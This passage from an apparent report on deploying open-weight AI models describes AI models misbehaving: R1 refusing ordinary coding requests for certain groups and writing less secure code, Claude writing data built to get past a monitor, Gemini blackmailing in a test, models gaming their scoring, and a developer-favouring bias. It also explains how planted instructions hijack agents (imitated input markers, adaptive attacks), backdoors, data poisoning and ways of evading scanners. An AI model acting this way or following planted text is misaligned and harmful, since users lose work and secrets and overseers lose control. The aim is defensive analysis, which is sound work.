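The signatories also argue that openness improves safety because more people can examine a model and report its flaws. Outsiders may be unable to detect the failures of a closed model. Openness does let more people test a model, as CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows. But a company can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights. The weights are hundreds of billions of numbers, and finding a hidden fault takes tests that many deployers don't know how to run.

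The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is a good example, though it doesn't show that defenders will always gain as much as attackers.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, challenged that assumption in a reply on 27 July. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be rigorously tested before release to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. If the tests reveal a serious danger after the weights have been released, nobody can recall them.

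Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The article describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign the letter. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models that compete with free ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticises Amodei's proposals for treating AI capability as dangerous mainly in the hands of the wrong state, which it considers a policy position rather than a safety argument. It adds that the break-in at Hugging Face, which it calls the most instructive event in this area, involved no open weights.

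A company could sign the letter without believing that every release was safe. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed after the letter first appeared. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

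Much of this argument concerns harm to the public, which is separate from whether a company can run such a model responsibly. A company that uses GLM-5.2 to sort invoices doesn't add to the risk from biological weapons, but it needs staff who can test the model, watch its logs and replace it when something goes wrong. Airbnb can probably afford to hire them, but a small firm that installs the same model may have nobody who knows this work is needed.

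Just Security's proposal could help with part of this. Under it, the US government would promptly test Chinese models, publish the results and write standards covering risks such as hijacking and backdoors. The standards would be voluntary at first, but contracts and government purchasing could later make them binding. The proposal opposes an immediate ban because a ban can't recall copies that people already have. Its estimate for the cost of a robust testing body is $60 million a year.

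Shared testing makes sense because one good evaluation can serve thousands of deployers, but the results have to arrive in time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and the results were published on 17 July. A company that installed the model on the first day ran it for a month without those results. No central body can read a company's logs or notice that its agent has opened the wrong file, so a small deployer would still need help from a host or a contractor.

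### When access disappears

Companies that depend on a closed model can lose access to it, as happened in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that, to make sure it complied, Anthropic shut both models off for every customer, including those the order was not meant to exclude.

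The loss was temporary, and Anthropic had a newer Fable model by September. But an agent in the middle of a long job can't wait for a government and a supplier to resolve a dispute. The order also created work for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the directive, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check AI users' nationality.

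A company that runs its own copy of the weights on its own machines is much better protected against a sudden shutdown, since the developer cannot switch the model off remotely. But legal restrictions could still force it to stop using a working model. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could use existing powers to bar American firms from hosting particular Chinese models, and the chairs of the House committees want to keep such models out of federal contract work.

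Renting the model from a host weakens the protection further, because a host that lost its right to offer K3 could cut off its customers as quickly as Anthropic did. A smaller model on the company's own hardware could be the backup that Forrester suggests, provided the company has already tested it on the jobs it would take over.

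## Tests of whether planted text can take over an agent

An agent on a company's own machines still reads text that outsiders wrote, such as emails, web pages and comments in code. Attackers can plant instructions in that text, and in one large public competition, participants got every model tested to follow some of them. Open-weight models have become much better at resisting well-known attacks, but they do worse against attackers who keep adjusting the wording until the attack works.

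### Why a model can mistake data for orders

Language models do not separate commands from data the way ordinary programs do. A spreadsheet can add up a column of numbers without treating a note in the next cell as a command. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the material for the task into one input. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the model receives the request and the emails as a single stretch of text and has to work out which sentences are commands.

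Harnesses mark where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But this learned behavior can fail, and an attacker can write text that imitates the markers. The attacker can do this without access to the company's systems, by planting the text in something the agent will read.

### Why long jobs raise the exposure

An agent on a longer job usually reads more documents, and each one from outside gives an attacker another opportunity. If each planted message independently has a 0.5% chance of working, and the agent reads 200 of them, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

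Repetition helps an attacker, but less than the simple formula predicts, because real attempts aren't independent. CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and repeated each attempt 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% with repetition. If every attack had at least a 10% chance on each try, the rate would have been about 93% or higher, so some attacks must have hardly ever worked.

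Long jobs also tend to need more tools, and a hijacked agent can misuse any of them. A hijacked agent that can only read files might give its user a misleading summary, while one with email and a command line might send the files to a stranger.

People are also less likely to notice these attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that an agent's logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so most users see only its final message. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

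These are good reasons to expect more risk on long jobs. But each test by Dziemian and colleagues covered only one turn of the agent's work, so their results don't show how the risk grows over hundreds of steps.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI's private test, HijackEval, gives an agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attack in one of these to try to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks.

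CAISI first used 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, it picked the attack that worked best for each combination of task and route, then measured that attack on a separate set of scenarios. This makes the test fairly demanding, since a real attacker would also keep whatever worked. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

CAISI then ran a program that searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but for fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one route, which may be why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

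As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had filters, so some of their advantage may come from those. GLM-5.2 might do better if a deployer added filters.

The result is still a large change from September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, covers three DeepSeek models. Agents running the most secure one, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The announcement gives only the ratio, which could mean 6% against 0.5% or 96% against 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' services, so the results don't reflect any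 filters DeepSeek applies to its own service.

### A competition with 464 attackers

The security company Gray Swan ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from 2025. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

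Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Participants found at least one working attack on DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they could try on it, compared with 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5.

The organisers of this competition asked providers to switch off their filters, so the results partly answer the question that CAISI's test leaves open. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still did better than the open-weight ones, so filters can't be the only reason for their advantage. But the worst result came from a closed model, so choosing a closed model doesn't guarantee good resistance. Choosing a capable model doesn't guarantee it either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, and across all the models the correlation between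 those scores and resistance was weak enough to be due to chance.

Dziemian and colleagues later tested every model against a selection of the successful attacks. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses this asymmetry. An attacker who has found a way past a strong model can therefore often reuse it on a weaker one.

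Three types of attack carried over best, each succeeding about 30% of the time. One supplied the exact tool call the attacker wanted, another imitated the formatting that separates parts of the input, and the third imitated earlier messages from the user or the agent. The success of the last two is direct evidence that models can't reliably tell real markers from fake ones.

Attackers in the competition could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, advantages they would rarely have in practice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for attacks on a single turn. But an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day could meet so many attacks that even a success rate of 0.5% would matter.

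### The same models in two other tests

The safety tests in *K2-Horizon* gave much worse results for recent open-weight models. The institute collected 311 tasks from five public benchmarks. In 194 of them the user openly asks for something harmful, and in 40 the user's request is innocent but the material contains planted instructions. Another 20 test whether a user can lead the agent towards harm in small steps, and the remaining 57 are ordinary tasks. All four models used the same harness and tools and attempted every task once.

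Another language model read the full record of each run and rated the harm from 0 to 3. The table counts ratings of 2 and 3, which mean the agent made usable progress towards the harmful goal.

| Model | Harm after an open request | Harm after planted instructions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 34.0% | 62.5% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.0% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
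| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.5% | 60.0% | 86.0% |

GLM-5.2 resisted planted instructions best, as it did among the open-weight models in CAISI's test. However, it beat Kimi K3 by only six tasks out of 40, which could be chance. It also completed the fewest ordinary tasks.

All four models did much worse when the harmful instruction came from a document instead of the user. The institute concludes that K2-Horizon detects danger mainly from words associated with attacks and gives too little weight to what an action does or who authorised it. Planted text can avoid those words by describing a harmful action as a routine step.

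Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports much lower failure rates for some of the same models. Reflection AI tested its own open-weight model, Beam, and ten others on two sets of tasks adapted from public benchmarks. Every attack used the same template, a message in a tool's output, written as if it came from the user, that asked the agent to do something else first. Kimi K3 completed the attacker's goal in one of about 1,500 attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 18% of attempts on one set and 10% on the other. Both models had failed 60% of the time in the institute's test.

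Looser scoring explains only part of this gap. The institute counts partial progress as harm, but 55% of K2-Horizon's runs with planted instructions got the highest rating, which requires a substantial or complete result. The difference in attacks probably matters more, because Reflection AI's template comes from a public benchmark and developers may have trained their models to resist it or similar ones. The harness, the choice of tasks and mistakes by the judging model could also contribute. A company can't take any of these percentages as the risk for its own agent.

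### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

A fixed attack uses wording chosen before the tester has seen how the model responds, but a real attacker can see what fails and change it. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Their testers wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the tasks and measuring their success on the rest, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

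Defences have also failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

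The fixed attack worked on Beam about 3% of the time. Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario and learns from the responses. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found at least one working attack in most scenarios. A deployer should ask for the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

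Failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on the defence of the same name, but the attacking program never got useful feedback to learn from. The paper therefore does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness, and claims protection only against fixed attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its filter held up against an automated search, which is encouraging, though a different attacker might have got through. The same caution applies to CAISI's results for GLM-5.2.

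Open weights make adaptive attacks easier to prepare. An attacker can download the model a company uses and test attacks on it for as long as they like, whereas the provider of a closed model might notice thousands of suspicious attempts. The attacker still has to guess the company's harness, instructions and tools, so the company has good reason to keep those private.

### What a deployer can add

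The easiest defence to add is an instruction to the model, and Reflection AI's harness includes one to treat tool outputs as data, take orders only from the user, and ignore any instructions elsewhere. The table covers seven of the 11 models and gives each result for the first set of tasks, then the second. The last column shows by how many percentage points the instruction changed the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

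| Model | Attacks that worked without the instruction | Attacks that worked with it | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% and 45.4% | 1.1% and 4.6% | none |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% and 38.6% | 5.2% and 11.6% | −1.1 and −3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% and 10.0% | 0.5% and 0.7% | +2.0 and −5.0 |
| Beam | 3.1% and 3.6% | 0.3% and 0% | −1.0 and +1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% and 0% | none | −1.0 and −5.0 |
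| Kimi K3 | 0% and 0.2% | none | 0 and −3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | none | none | −2.1 and +3.3 |

The second set has only 60 ordinary tasks, so a 5-point loss is three tasks and may be noise. The gains for the weaker models are much too large to be luck, and any deployer can add the instruction, which is a few lines in a prompt. But Reflection AI measured those gains against only one fixed attack. Gray Swan's adaptive test used other harnesses, so it doesn't show whether the instruction helps against a persistent attacker.

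An instruction like this also doesn't cover bad information, because bad information doesn't have to look like an order and an agent is supposed to use information it finds. In another of Gray Swan's tests, Beam adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum in 6 of 44 runs because the fix made the software pass its tests.

A filter can check incoming text for planted instructions before the model reads it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one such filter, PIGuard, reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to zero on every model, and several other defences reduced it to single digits. But these defences often substantially reduced the amount of useful work the agents did, and most of them let some attacks through again once a program had rewritten the attacks.

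Two of the defences in *AutoDojo* instead track where each piece of information came from. A company could, for example, forbid web page text from determining who receives a payment. Rewording the planted text doesn't get round such a rule. But the protection is only as good as the rules, which someone has to write for each kind of job.

Checks in ordinary code also held up well in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). An adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a program that checked each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This works when a company can specify exactly what must not get out. The researchers didn't test harmful tool calls, but a company could use similar code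 to refuse payments to anyone who isn't on an allowlist. Code that recognises a misleading summary would be much harder to write.

Deployers can also train an open-weight model to refuse harmful steps. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open-weight models to make a plan, check it for danger when necessary, and then act or refuse. During training, another model compared complete runs and chose the safer run in each pair. This favors refusing a planted instruction immediately over following it and stopping late.

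The gains against planted instructions were modest, and one model got worse:

| Model | Attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per turn on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% | 124 → 182 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% | 1,172 → 262 |
| Phi-4 | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% | 230 → 175 |

Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless requests in a separate test. Training reduced that to 19% and made the model more useful, but also easier to hijack. Qwen3-4B benefited mainly because it stopped reasoning in long, unproductive loops. A deployer who trains a model this way therefore needs to measure hijacking again, even if the model has improved overall.

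Training agents on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* similarly found that this training is brittle when the examples cover too few attack strategies.

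The institute behind K2-Horizon advises deployers to have a person approve consequential actions and to restrict the agent's access to files and code. It says its results don't support leaving any of its models unattended or giving them broad authority, particularly when they read untrusted material. Network restrictions can limit where a hijacked agent sends data, but a person may still have to catch a wrong payment or a deleted record. Approval takes a lot of staff time on a job with hundreds of steps, so it makes most sense for the few steps the company couldn't easily undo.

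## Tests for unwanted behaviour inside downloaded weights

An agent can do harm even if nobody plants text in what it reads, because the downloaded model may already be faulty. Someone may have deliberately trained a backdoor into the weights, or ordinary training may have produced unwanted behaviour that the developer didn't notice. The deployer may also have weakened the model's safety by training it further, and the files that come with the weights may contain harmful code. The deployer can check the code by reading it, but mostly has to run the model to find faults in the weights.

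### Code that comes with the weights

Some publishers ask users to run Python files supplied with the weights, as Moonshot AI does for K3.1 Pro with the "trust_remote_code" option. Using the weights requires code that defines what each layer of the model computes, and common loading libraries contain that code for well-known designs but not for new kinds of layer. Such requests are usually innocent, but the files run with the same permissions as the program that loads the model.

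This danger is clear without an experiment because the option's purpose is to run the publisher's code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning and software security as the first defence. A deployer can also read the Python files, keep the exact version it read, and first load the model on a machine with no credentials or network connection. Once the library supports the model's design, the deployer can stop using the publisher's code.

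### Deliberate backdoors

*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024, reports the best-known experiments on backdoors in language models. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better. The experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often released models contain one, since the researchers installed these backdoors themselves.

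Later work found that an attacker needs very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work.

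The largest of these models was trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 420,000 of them, or 0.00016%. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make bigger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays the same as models grow, someone who can edit a few hundred web pages might plant a backdoor without the developer knowing. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. In those tests, the trigger made a Meta model answer harmful requests it otherwise refused.

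These results don't show whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a model like Kimi K3, which is about 200 times larger than the largest model in the experiment. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour to teach than, for example, sending files to a stranger. In a related test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

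Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

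The same effect appeared with two other kinds of data. One was nineteenth-century bird names that are no longer used, and the other was examples of an assistant gaming its scoring when instructed to care only about passing the grading script. The percentages are for Qwen3-8B, on prompts that contained the trigger.

| Behaviour after training | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
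| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers like someone from the nineteenth century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears together with the task of writing number lists, so training can't separate their effects and mostly ties German to the task. The German therefore doesn't appear when someone asks for a short story. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation, and the name can appear in any conversation.

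A company therefore can't clear a dataset by training a model on it alone and finding nothing wrong, because the problem might not appear until the company adds its own harmless records. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. It required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and in the German experiment it disappeared without the trigger. The language models tested had only 4 billion or 8 billion parameters.

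### Habits that nobody intended

The most detailed study of an unintended behaviour in a widely used open-weight model is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. It reports that certain political terms made DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, write less secure code. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't have caused the result.

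The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the coding, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of descriptions, collecting 30,250 answers from each model. Another language model rated how vulnerable the code was. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated.

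When the prompt had no added description, 19% of R1's answers had vulnerabilities. When it described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike reports this as an increase of almost 50%, measured relative to the 19% rate. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

Each combination covered 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 answers were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Among 121 combinations, one gap of that size could be luck, but several related terms, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects, which is more convincing. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 to build a web application for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe security flaws. A similar request for a football fan club produced much less serious flaws.

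R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the job, followed by a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, training must have put this behaviour into the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training on approved political views taught R1 to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association also affected the code it wrote. This explanation is plausible but untested, because outsiders can't retrain R1 without the political training.

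Unwanted behaviour can also pass from one model to another. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced some of Gemini's odd behaviour, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, to the teacher model whose answers it had learned from. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples from the training data did not get rid of the behaviour, but replacing the teacher's answers with another model's did. This matters for open-weight models because their developers also train them on text from other models. Even if a developer publishes its training data, a reader may not be able to spot the examples that caused a fault.

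### Safety lost in further training

A company that trains a model further for its own work can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that even common, harmless training sets weakened refusals. Harmful examples weakened them more, and ten were enough to remove most of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models tested are now old, but the finding gives companies a reason to repeat their safety tests after any further training.

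Further training can damage more than a model's refusals. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of misalignment after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports than after training them on insecure code.

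A model usually becomes misaligned only when much of its training data is bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports tests with 6,000 training examples, in which misalignment appeared once the share of bad examples reached a threshold between 25% and 75%. However, a pattern inside the model that researchers had linked to misalignment became active at 5%, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. So a clean test result doesn't mean that the training had no effect.

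Training on harmless data may cause problems too, but the evidence is weaker. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B scored as misaligned after training on several ordinary datasets. The researchers read the answers and found that the usual scoring method had counted some that didn't fit the definition, though they still think some of the effect is real. A company that uses an automatic judge should read a sample of the answers the judge marks as bad before rejecting the model.

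Repair can be quick. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 steps of training on correct health information reduced misalignment to 0.5%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common repairs can hide misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the original bad training data. In the third row of the table above, for example, Qwen3-8B stayed as safe as the untrained model under a normal assistant instruction and got worse only under the instruction used with the bad examples. A deployer should therefore test a repaired model on prompts like those it saw in training, as well as on general questions.

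Screening the training data helps but can be evaded. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude had unlimited attempts against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play.

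That test is demanding, because an outside attacker wouldn't normally have the company's monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences. But many small companies screen data with publicly available tools, which an attacker can also download. A company that buys training data, or has a model write it, is more exposed than one that uses records it already knows well.

### How much a clean test proves

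If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent runs, the model's failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A model that fails on a fraction *p* of calls has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of succeeding in all *n* runs. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million calls. If an agent calls the model 300 times per job and each call fails independently at that rate, about 9% of jobs will include a failure. The company would need three million clean runs to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million calls.

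The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the model's real work. Running one prompt 10,000 times shows how reliably the model handles that prompt but gives very little information about others. A company that tested DeepSeek-R1 only on neutral coding tasks would have found vulnerabilities in 19% of answers and missed the effect of the political terms, however many tasks it ran.

The calculation doesn't cover backdoors whose triggers were missing from the tests. The model could fail every time it meets the trigger and still pass all 10,000 runs. Testers can't realistically guess any but the shortest triggers, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion three-token phrases. The attacker already knows the phrase and could put it in an email or web page that the agent will read. Agent hijacking uses the same route, but a backdoor trigger wouldn't need to look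 like an instruction.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Since ordinary tests will probably miss a trigger, researchers look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model. Microsoft's scanner uses three such traces. It first feeds the model special markers from the model's chat format, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data. Backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples more than the clean ones, so the trigger may appear in the output.

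The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less varied. Part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights, so companies that deploy open-weight models can use it, unlike customers of closed models.

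The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to detect, because there are many ways to write such code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a test of insecure-code backdoors, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. A backdoor in a company's coding agent would probably be more like these than like one that produces a fixed phrase.

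A model may also leak too little of its training data for the scanner to detect a backdoor whose trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps depend on that step finding something.

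The largest test of detection, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), covers about 800 models with deliberate backdoors, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Its most successful method added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

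This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. A real defender would include it only by luck, which is realistic for a single common token but not for a long phrase. A trigger can also rank first and still hardly stand out, as in one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, where 97% of the random tokens changed the label. Automated searches for the best trigger never found the real one and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

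One of the backdoors made the model negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up, without changing its other answers. It had no trigger phrase, so a defender who didn't already suspect that subject would have nothing to search for. Another backdoor, trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which makes it easier to find by accident.

A deployer may still find signs of a backdoor without finding its trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10 percentage points. Detecting a change in scores requires a clean version of the model. A company has one if it downloads a stranger's modified copy of a well-known model, but not if the model is completely new.

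Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the model. A fixed rule for analysing the weights identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with well under a billion parameters. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the rule, the trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, but no longer ranked first overall. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can therefore evade it, as with the defences against planted text.

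Another approach is to monitor the model for unusual internal activity while it runs. A detector's score is how often it rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a score above 99% on models like Anthropic's sleeper agents. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 94% for every method on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but detectors based on internal activity had more trouble with a complex trigger.

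These detectors may also work less well on backdoors from initial training, the stage at which poisoned web pages would enter. Most test models get their backdoors in fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) argues that a backdoor from initial training can use the model's normal mechanisms, so its activity may not look unusual.

A scan before installation can't rule out a backdoor that becomes active later. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model activated the backdoor. A company that adapts a downloaded model therefore needs to scan it after the last round of training. No current scanner can certify that a large model has no backdoor, but a scan can catch careless attacks and costs little compared with deploying the model.

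### Whether the country of origin is a useful guide

Most developers, including American and European ones, don't disclose their training data. If a few hundred poisoned web pages can create a backdoor, any model trained on the public web could have one, and even an honest developer in a friendly country might not notice it.

Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, according to CrowdStrike. R1's refusals to write code for requests involving Falun Gong fit those rules well, while the Western models in the study almost always wrote it. A Chinese origin is therefore a good reason to test how a model handles politically sensitive subjects, even in technical work.

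CrowdStrike's study is a poor guide to the general quality of R1's code. Without the added descriptions, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open-weight model. CrowdStrike also chose many terms that are sensitive in China and included no comparable list for the United States, so the study can't show whether American models have political triggers.

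Developers' commercial interests may leave biases too. In an interview by Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This bias is a much milder problem than insecure code, but it also depends on context, and an ordinary test would miss it.

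The best argument for considering a model's origin is that tests can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor. A defence contractor could reasonably reject a model whose developer answers to a rival government, even with no evidence against that model. The contractor would have to check American products too, since some contain Chinese models, as Composer 2 did. A model from elsewhere would still need testing. For most companies, the method in CrowdStrike's study is more useful than a list of approved countries. They can run the same tasks with and without the names of their own customers, places and products, and check whether the quality of the work changes.

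## What isolated hosting and blocked network access can guarantee

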